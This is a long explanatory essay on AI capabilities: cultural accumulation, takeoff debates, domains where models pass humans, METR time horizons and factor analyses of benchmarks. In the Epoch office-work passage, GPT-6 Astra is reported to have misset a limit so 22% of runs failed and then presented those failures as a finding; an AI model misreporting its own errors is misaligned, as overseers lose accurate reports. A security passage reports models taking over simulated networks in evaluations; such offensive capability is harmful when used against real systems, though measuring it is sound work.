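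This is a strong reply to the argument from IQ, because the smartest chimpanzee would also be a terrible guide to what humans can do. The reply shows that Chollet's evidence doesn't rule out a powerful lone mind, but it doesn't show that such a mind is likely.

Yudkowsky's main positive example is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. People had built up knowledge of the board game Go over many centuries, and no one could have recreated it alone. AlphaGo Zero started without any human games, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human. He also cites a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. This shows how badly large groups can combine their thinking, though Kasparov also relied on culture, since he had learned from generations of chess players.

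*Limits to Learning* accepts the Go example but denies that it generalises. A program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won each one, so it never runs out of data. Elsewhere, knowledge comes from trying things and often failing, which takes time however clever you are. The essay poses a choice between having an IQ of 200 and having immediate access to every research paper from the next fifty years. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, similarly argues that cumulative culture is central to human success and that we have less to fear from an explosion in machine intelligence than many people think.

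The value of a lone mind probably depends on the field. Mathematics and programming are much like Go, because a computer can check a proof or run a program immediately. Finding out whether a drug is safe after ten years of use takes far longer, though a better mind might still choose better experiments or learn more from each one. Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI reply that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot. He guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, but their computers and laboratories didn't, progress might speed up about fifty times, so bottlenecks would limit the speedup without preventing it.

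Yudkowsky has also debated the ape comparison with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who objects that evolution selected our ancestors for survival and reproduction, not for building technology. He thinks human progress looked sudden because the ability to accumulate culture appeared as a side effect and then grew quickly. AI developers aim for useful abilities from the start, so he expects smoother progress. Richard Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that part of the sudden human rise came from a cultural shift that AI training won't repeat. On this view, starting to accumulate culture was a far bigger step than getting slightly better at it. An AI slightly better than people would then be like a brilliant colleague, very useful but still one contributor among billions.

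This argument depends partly on what chimpanzees were missing. If a few simple changes would have made them much better at accumulating culture, selection for culture could have produced those changes far earlier, and our rise would have been less abrupt. A commenter in *continuing the takeoffs debate* thought Ngo was too quick to rest the argument on this one question. Nobody can test it by experiment, so the history of apes is weak evidence about how quickly AI will improve.

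### AI starts with human culture

Unlike a child raised in the jungle, a new language model begins with knowledge that took humans thousands of years to accumulate, because developers train it on a large share of what people have written. If culture is what made humans powerful, a machine that can absorb most of it in a few months has a large advantage over any one person.

An AI trained on text doesn't learn all of human culture. The Polar Inuit lost the kayak because the knowledge was in people's heads and hands, and plenty of practical knowledge is still held that way. A surgeon's feel for tissue or a manager's sense of whom to trust may never appear in text. Video, robots and records of people at work could supply some of what is missing.

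Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans draw a different lesson from the same facts. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which also help people use information that others have gathered. They argue that we should not see the models mainly as intelligent agents.

An AI model can be both a cultural technology and an able problem-solver. Most of its knowledge comes from people, but this doesn't limit what it can do with that knowledge. Physicists also get most of their knowledge from other people, and they do more than store it and pass it on. In 2025, models solved new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which a library, another cultural technology, can't do.

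*Machine culture* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2023), which Henrich co-wrote, describes how machines take part in cultural change by affecting how ideas are produced, spread and selected. Recommendation algorithms influence which ideas people come across, and chatbots pass on what they have learned from human text. Programs can also introduce new ideas, such as Go moves that professional players learned from AI and began to use.

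### Culture among machines

AI systems can also learn from one another. Jonathan Cook and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), using simple agents that learned by trial and error. The tasks included remembering sequences and finding short routes between cities. Each generation could observe the one before it but also had to explore for itself. These agents did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. The tasks were small and simulated, but the result is what the cultural account predicts, and it suggests that cumulative culture does not require human brains.

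Machines have some advantages as members of a collective brain. As Yudkowsky notes, every new human starts learning from scratch, whereas a program can copy what it knows. In Henrich's model, exact copying means α is 0. No population is then too small to keep a skill, and a group of machines would not forget how to make kayaks if its oldest members died. A developer can also run thousands of copies of one model at once, so it may be wrong to imagine "a lone superhuman mind". Some of those copies could work on improving AI.

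But exact copies don't vary, so β is 0 as well, and copying never improves the skill. New ideas have to come from differences in what the copies try or experience. A thousand copies of one model may make the same mistakes and settle on the same mediocre plan, as American carmakers once did with petrol engines. Developers could counter this by using different models, giving copies different information, or keeping groups apart for a while before they compare results. In the experiments with people, partly connected groups were also more likely to build on what they had learned.

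## In which domains have machines passed humans, and in what order?

For decades machines passed humans one game at a time, with a new system for each. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, could play only chess, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, could play only Go. These systems could also have strange weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues described a strategy that reliably defeated one of the strongest Go programs, because the program misjudged whether large ring-shaped groups of stones were safe. Human players could learn the strategy and win without a computer's help.

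In the last few years, general-purpose language models have begun to pass humans in several fields at once. A single model can prove a theorem and plan a small business. The strongest public models in late 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

### From exam questions to open problems

Models passed experts on science questions in 2024. That September OpenAI reported, in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, that its model o1 had outscored people with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Researchers also wrote harder tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions from many subjects, but some of the answer keys were unreliable. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Sixteen of the official answers were wrong or made no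 physical sense, so a physicist who got all 99 right would have scored about 84%.

Mathematics followed quickly. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026). AI achieved that score in July 2025. FrontierMath, a benchmark of original and very difficult problems, was expected to last much longer. Benjamin Todd, a writer more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September, according to his *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). On the benchmark's hardest tier, GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

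In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It had been open since 1859 and was perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. A computer checked that each step followed from earlier ones, so readers don't have to trust the model. Models have also started working on open problems in other sciences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable 5.2 solved two in theoretical physics.

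In programming, as in mathematics, contests came before professional work. A Google DeepMind model reached gold-medal level at the world finals of the main university programming contest in September 2025. Contest problems are short and self-contained, but professionals have to write code that fits into a large program and that other people can maintain. The coding company Cognition tests this with *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), which grades software changes on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in a comparison that Anthropic published in November. On the hardest part of an earlier version, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% in June, compared with 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*.

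Security work changed even faster. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can take over simulated company networks. A model first took over the institute's small, weakly defended network in April 2026. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest network, unaided, in every run that finished, at a median cost of $168. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) describes the test. The designers had hardened the network and not planted a way in, so the model had to do original security research. However, it faced no active defenders, ran without its usual safeguards, and had extra access at the start because of a setup error.

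The leading models also differ in their strengths. GPT-6 Astra led on maths benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law and chip design. It came first overall, but they thought it was bad at software engineering.

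### Freelance projects, office work and robots

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can do paid freelance work. It has 240 real projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis, worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare each AI result with a paid professional's work and count it as a success only if it is at least as good.

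When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Within eight months, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5 did far better than earlier AI models, but the prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional. In another, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom and submitted it, but its 3D model of the room was malformed.

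Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do the work of its own staff (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every result, so the score doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the job. They did well on clearly defined work such as coding, and worse when they had to use judgment. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on how much other models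 could write so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about those models.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, scored 65% and 82% respectively, though they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Neither met the employee standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and prefer their own output to better human work.

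Robots are further behind, although they are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks systems for controlling robots, and the top two are now language models that do it by writing code. On one benchmark that uses real robots, the best of them fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Playground has a commercial interest because it sells robot evaluations, but these figures don't make robots look capable.

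| Domain | When machines reached expert level | Best result by late 2026 | Human comparison | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 | Programs far stronger than any person | Deep Blue beat the world champion | The best programs play little else |
| Go | 2016 | Programs far stronger than any person | AlphaGo beat a top champion 4–1 | Blind spots that people can exploit |
| Science questions | 2024 | Solutions to two open physics problems | People with PhDs scored lower on GPQA Diamond | Faulty answer keys obscure the top scores |
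| Mathematics | 2025 in contests, 2026 in research | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Mathematicians had tried since 1859 | Unclear how well models choose problems |
| Programming | 2025 in contests | 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 | What a project's maintainer would accept | About half the score is still missing |
| Security | 2026 | Took over the hardest test network in every finished run | Models found thousands of software flaws that people had missed | No active defenders in the test |
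| Slay the Spire, a video game | Not yet | 20% of runs won at the hardest setting | About 85% for top players | Long games with little room for error |
| Elementary questions | 2026, on a single try | 96–98% on a single try | 90.8% on a single try | Consistency, especially with images |
| Epoch's office work | Not yet | 82% of the employee standard | 100% is acceptable work | Judgment |
| Freelance projects | Not yet | 15.8% as good as a professional's | Work by paid professionals | Professional finish |
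| Robotics | Not yet | One in ten of the hardest tasks | The index compares robot systems, not people | Slow and expensive |

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can do. It first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which gives the chance that the model will succeed at a task of length *t*. In simplified form, the curve is:

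*P*(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is ½, so the time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

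A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to mean how long a model can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not imply a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

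METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a horizon of under four minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but about every three months among models released since 2024. Even people who study the trend closely have underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

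That estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, METR had measured how long humans took on only 5 and estimated the rest. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the abilities of new models as increasingly hard to measure.

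Doubling the length of a task may not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early growth in time horizons came from crossing this range.

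METR's main test covers software, machine learning and security, and uses tasks with answers that a computer can score. When METR studied other domains, it found similar exponential growth in time horizons but very different levels. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model that can do day-long tasks in one field might manage only tasks of a few minutes in another.

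In some fields the measure may not apply. The projects in the Remote Labor Index took professionals a median of 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon for software, succeeded on only about 4% of them. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

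### Mistakes on easy questions

Most benchmarks get harder as models improve, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that are easy for people. In one, the test-taker sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that might change the names or the layout but require the same skill.

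The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right when given four tries at every question in a family. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. All five could get at least one answer right in every family, so they seemed to have the necessary abilities but to use them unreliably.

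Arithmetic explains some of this drop. If a model failed at random on 3% of tries, its chance of sixteen correct answers in a row would be 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The models did much better than that, which suggests that their mistakes cluster on certain questions. A user who knew which questions those were could avoid most of the mistakes.

Working with pen and paper, people got 90.8% of the original questions right, so the best models did better on a single try, even though the selection process should have favoured humans. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of four people had solved and that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. They didn't test people repeatedly, so we don't know how many people would get sixteen out of sixteen.

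Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, partly because 58% of the questions include an image. Letting a model reason for longer helped far less with visual perception than with text. A person who miscounts the mugs in an image can look again, but a model that misreads the image may only keep reasoning from its mistake.

The business professor Ethan Mollick thinks that simple errors are no longer the main problem. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, and he considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this definition. He asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model read Auden's scholarship and annotated the works on his list, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was joyless,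 and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it noticed none of them by itself.

Mollick describes a failure of taste on a project that would have taken people months, while Kelly and colleagues describe failures of perception on questions that take a minute. A model can have both weaknesses, so eliminating the failures of perception would not even out its abilities.

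### What predicts the order?

The order seems to depend most on how easily answers can be checked. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers, works best when a computer can do the grading. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising *MIT Technology Review*, attributes much of the progress in coding and maths to this method. It also reports weaker results when METR tried tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

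The difference appears even within programming. Models win contests in which a computer checks whether code runs correctly. It is harder to check whether a maintainer would want the code, and the best model scores about 49% on that measure.

AI judges are not yet accurate enough to make checking easy in every domain. The Center for AI Safety built one for freelance projects and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges. To catch the fake bathroom picture, for instance, the judge would have had to open the 3D file and inspect the room, and using professional software is one of the things today's models do worst. The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it could still be useful for comparing them.

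The difficulty of checking results can't by itself explain why robots have taken so long. Anyone can see whether a robot has put a cup on a shelf, but each attempt takes time and may break the cup. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. Simulating a soft towel or a greasy handle is much harder. Robots also have no training data comparable to the enormous amount of text people have written. The abundance of text probably explains why models mastered science exam questions before they could do much science.

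The computer game Slay the Spire fits none of these explanations well. It has a clear result, and people have been writing about it for nearly a decade. GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of games at the base difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where the best players win about 85%, according to Mantell and Stewart. A system trained only on this game might do much better. If so, the order in which machines pass humans depends on what developers choose to work on as well as on the tasks themselves. Playground similarly suspects that the newest language models are good with robots because their developers trained them specifically for it.

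### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts more easily than they could match one-year-olds at perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals see and move. We find these abilities easy because we don't notice the work involved. Abstract reasoning is much newer, and Moravec thought it seems difficult only because we are not very good at it.

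The record mostly fits Moravec's paradox. Machines proved the Riemann hypothesis before they could reliably count coffee mugs, and robots are near the bottom of the table. But the paradox explains little about the order among abstract tasks. Designing a useful experiment is as recent in evolutionary terms as proving a theorem, yet models are much worse at it. A better explanation for that difference is that proofs are easier to check.

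The paradox may also come partly from which cases people notice. People aren't surprised by tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, such as adding 3 and 4, or hard for both, such as predicting earthquakes. They remember the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. *Humanity's First Exam* deliberately selected questions that were easy for people and that a model had gotten wrong, so it shows that such questions exist but not how common they are.

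Still, the record is hard to fit onto a single ladder from toddlers through ordinary adults to geniuses, because current models would be on several rungs at once. This is evidence against the idea that machines will pass through human levels of ability in the order that children do. It doesn't refute the single-capacity view, because performance also depends on senses, bodies and practice, so a brilliant mathematician with poor eyesight might miscount the mugs too.

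### Do weak domains stay weak?

Machines can be behind in a domain and still improve there as fast as anywhere else. Suppose the time horizon in some domain is 100 times shorter than in software, but both double every four months. A factor of 100 is between six and seven doublings, so the weaker domain is a little over two years behind. If its horizon doubles only every eight months, the gap grows from a factor of 100 to a factor of 800 in two years, because the software horizon becomes 64 times longer and the other only 8 times longer. Even then, machines might eventually pass a fixed human standard in the weaker domain.

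Most of the weak domains with good records look like the first case. Models struggled to win Slay the Spire at all, but six months later they were winning over 90% of games at base difficulty. In robotics, systems made no measurable progress on tasks that need precision between August 2025 and August 2026. In the next three months, the best system's odds of outscoring a fixed rival rose 21-fold, according to Playground, so the flat year did not reflect a permanent barrier.

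But a few months of fast growth aren't a reliable guide either. Playground calculates that if the pace since September continued for a year, the best system would complete about nine in ten of the hardest tasks on real robots. At the slower pace of the last two years, it would complete about a quarter.

Judgment is the weakness most likely to last, because developers have no easy way to reward it. The evidence of progress is mixed. Anthropic's best score on Epoch's office tasks rose from 65% to 82% between October and November, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. These averages may hide some progress. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. If testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score can stay level while models take over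 more of the job.

### What a human baseline establishes

Whether a machine has passed humans depends on which humans it is compared with. Deep Blue beat the best individual player of its day. The baseline for Slay the Spire is also top players. The people who took *Humanity's First Exam*, however, were not specialists in relevant fields and sometimes made careless mistakes. For the Riemann hypothesis, the comparison is with every mathematician who had worked on the problem since 1859.

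METR takes its times from skilled professionals who average about five years' experience but start each task unfamiliar with the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often be quicker. A model with an eight-hour horizon may therefore be unable to do much of what an experienced employee does in a day.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that a machine that matches a person's IQ score may lack the abilities that usually go with it, and the same warning applies to work. If a designer has a portfolio of accurate, well-coded charts, an employer can assume that she would notice when one was too crowded to read. But when Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, the model included so much information that the result was hard to follow.

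## Do AI benchmark scores reduce to one factor?

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people do on mental tests. Researchers have therefore begun to analyse models the way psychologists analyse people, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

The first studies reached different answers. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 language models, which they named reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one dominant factor in the scores of 591 models. This factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They thought it resembled crystallised intelligence, the use of knowledge one already has, and saw little sign of fluid intelligence.

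### One large factor and some small ones

Later studies mostly support Ilić and Gignac. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, compared with the usual 40 or 50% for *g* in people. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so the factor alone would make any two of them correlate at about 0.58 or more.

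Scores on some tasks also predict scores on very different ones. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 models on more than 100,000 questions from 163 tasks. One factor explained almost 70% of the variance. The paper then predicted how well a model would do on 112 tasks it had not attempted, using its answers to 16 questions from other tasks. The predictions were off by less than seven percentage points on average. Some of that accuracy came from knowing how hard the tasks had been for 55 other models, but 16 answers would be much less useful if a model's abilities were unrelated.

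Even so, Krumdick and colleagues made better predictions when they described each model by several abilities instead of one. A standard check for the number of factors also supported up to three.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using over 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The structure that best predicted answers they had held back had one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Its lead was small, with an average error of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for a general factor alone and 0.22 for separate factors alone. But the general factor helps explain why scores on different benchmarks correlate, which separate factors alone can't do.

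### Release dates, model size and shared data

The general factor is larger in AI models than in people, but that doesn't mean models have a more unified intelligence. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so benchmarks would correlate even if the skills they test were unrelated.

Krakauer tried to separate the two explanations. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had results on all five of his core benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school maths problems), MATH (competition maths) and HumanEval (short programs). The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance.

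Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark. Suppose it had accounted for 60% on all five, and nothing else connected them. Any two benchmarks would then correlate at 0.6, and the first component would account for

(1 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 68%

of the variance without any general ability at all.

Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. All ten correlations were still positive, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. A model that was better at maths than its date predicted was usually better at programming too. The sample was only nineteen models, but time clearly does not fully explain the correlations.

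Models released in the same month can also differ greatly in size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 models on 19 difficult tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 after adjustment for each model's number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in its network. A dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it.

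Kearns argued that this general factor appeared only because the models differed in size. A new analysis that included model size and allowed for S-shaped growth in scores found two large factors instead of one dominant factor, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. However, the split was almost the same (41% and 37%) when the analysis allowed for S-shaped growth but left size out, so the change was mostly due to the new curve.

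A factor that rises with network size could also be real. If larger networks are better at almost everything, size is a common cause of their scores, just as hours of training might be a common cause of an athlete's results in running and jumping. We would still need to know what the larger networks do differently.

Training data could also cause benchmark scores to correlate. If one company collects much better text than its rivals, its models may improve at chemistry, law and history together, even if the network handles each subject separately. This is close to Thomson's theory of human intelligence, in which tests correlate because they draw on many of the same small elements. Data that every company has equally would not have this effect, because it would not make some models better than others.

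Large samples don't remove these problems. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the leaderboard are altered or merged versions of a few base models. Counting them as separate test-takers is a bit like studying human intelligence by testing thousands of people from a handful of families. The identity of the submitter, which partly reflects how a model was trained and documented, explained about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the type of network did.

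The choice of benchmarks matters too. The ADeLe Team, which rates how much each task demands of 18 abilities, argues that a general factor in models, like *g* in people, leaves out any ability that all those tested have or all lack. It says researchers have found different numbers of factors because they used changing sets of models and narrow sets of benchmarks.

Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, though the ADeLe Team thinks these claims are inconsistent. A factor describes how models differ from one another, while jaggedness usually describes how they differ from people. All models could be bad at counting coffee mugs in a picture, for example, and their scores could still show a very strong general factor.

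### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer thinks that the general factor was strongest when companies were mostly building larger versions of similar models, and that it declined as they began to specialise. He divided the models into four periods and analysed four of his benchmarks (all but GPQA Diamond) in each:

| Period | Models with complete scores | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
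| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, arrived in the last period, but that period contains only four models. If their scores on the four benchmarks were random numbers, the first component would still account for roughly 60% of the variance on average, because with so few models some pattern always appears by chance. We therefore can't tell from the 64% figure whether these models shared a weak general factor or none.

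The two middle periods make a better comparison, though seven or eight models is still a small sample. The drop from 92% to 80% may be a sign of specialisation, as Krakauer believes, but the benchmarks may also have caused it. As models approach a perfect score on a test, the differences between their scores shrink, and noise accounts for more of the remaining variation. Correlations with other tests then fall even if the models are no more specialised than before.

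Krakauer also looked for specialisation beneath the general factor. He removed the first component from the five core benchmarks and correlated the residuals. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and their mean was −0.24. He concluded that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another.

The negative mean isn't evidence for this, because the calculation would produce it anyway. All five benchmarks had nearly the same weight in the first component, between 0.44 and 0.46, so removing that component is almost the same as subtracting a model's average score from each of its scores. For example, a model with standardised scores of 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 has an average of 1.0, and subtracting it leaves 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4. The model is above the mean on every test, but two of the remainders are negative, and all five add up to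 zero.

They add up to zero for every model, so their sum has no variance. Let *v* be the variance of the leftovers on each benchmark, assuming it is the same for all five, and let *c* be the average covariance between two benchmarks. (A covariance is a correlation before dividing by the spread of the scores.) The variance of the sum contains five variances and ten pairs of benchmarks, each counted twice:

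5*v* + 20*c* = 0

So *c* = −*v*/4, and the average correlation is *c*/*v* = −0.25. With *k* tests, it is −1/(*k* − 1). Krakauer's −0.24 is almost exactly the value that five equally weighted tests must produce, whether or not any model has sacrificed one skill for another. Similarly, a student who gets over 90% in every subject still has some marks below her own average.

The individual correlations are more informative, since some are far from −0.25. With the first component removed, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at +0.59, GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at −0.80. Krakauer interprets the first pair as reasoning and the second as carrying out procedures. But GSM8K and HumanEval are also the easier tests. As models get stronger, their scores rise first on easy tests and then, once those scores are near the maximum, on hard ones. A single ability could therefore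 produce the same two clusters.

He reports that no second factor passed a comparison with randomly shuffled data, but the test could not have found one in these data even if it existed. The five standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 5, and the first component accounted for 4.5 of it. That left only about 0.5, and a second component needed more than 1.48 to pass.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

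The best-known attempt to describe models with one number is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It addresses the problem that no single benchmark can measure progress over many years. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score zero on FrontierMath, and today's best models would all get nearly full marks on many tests from 2020.

The index links benchmarks through models that have taken more than one of them. If models A and B took an easy test, and models B and C took a hard one, B's results make it possible to compare A with C. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the equation:

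score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 would score 12%, a model at 160 would score 73%, and a model at 174 would score 92%.

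A computer estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope from the scores, adjusting them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These cover only about a fifth of the possible pairings, but there was enough overlap to connect the models and benchmarks.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, the previous best. GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied with it. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

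The index is a single number, but it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. It also predicted METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If maths and coding were largely separate abilities in these models, we would expect a bigger gap between those last two figures.

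These correlations have the same weakness as Krakauer's 90% figure. The data on time horizons, for instance, include models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank GPT-2 below Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI warns that model rankings may be less consistent across benchmarks that cover only recent models.

The index also can't show that capability has one dimension, because it assumes this. Ho and colleagues say the assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. The index's errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than it predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Greg Burnham of Epoch found a second component in similar data and named it "Claudiness". Epoch AI therefore publishes separate indexes for maths, software engineering and security, and cautions that a highly specialised model can excel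 in its field but get a low general score.

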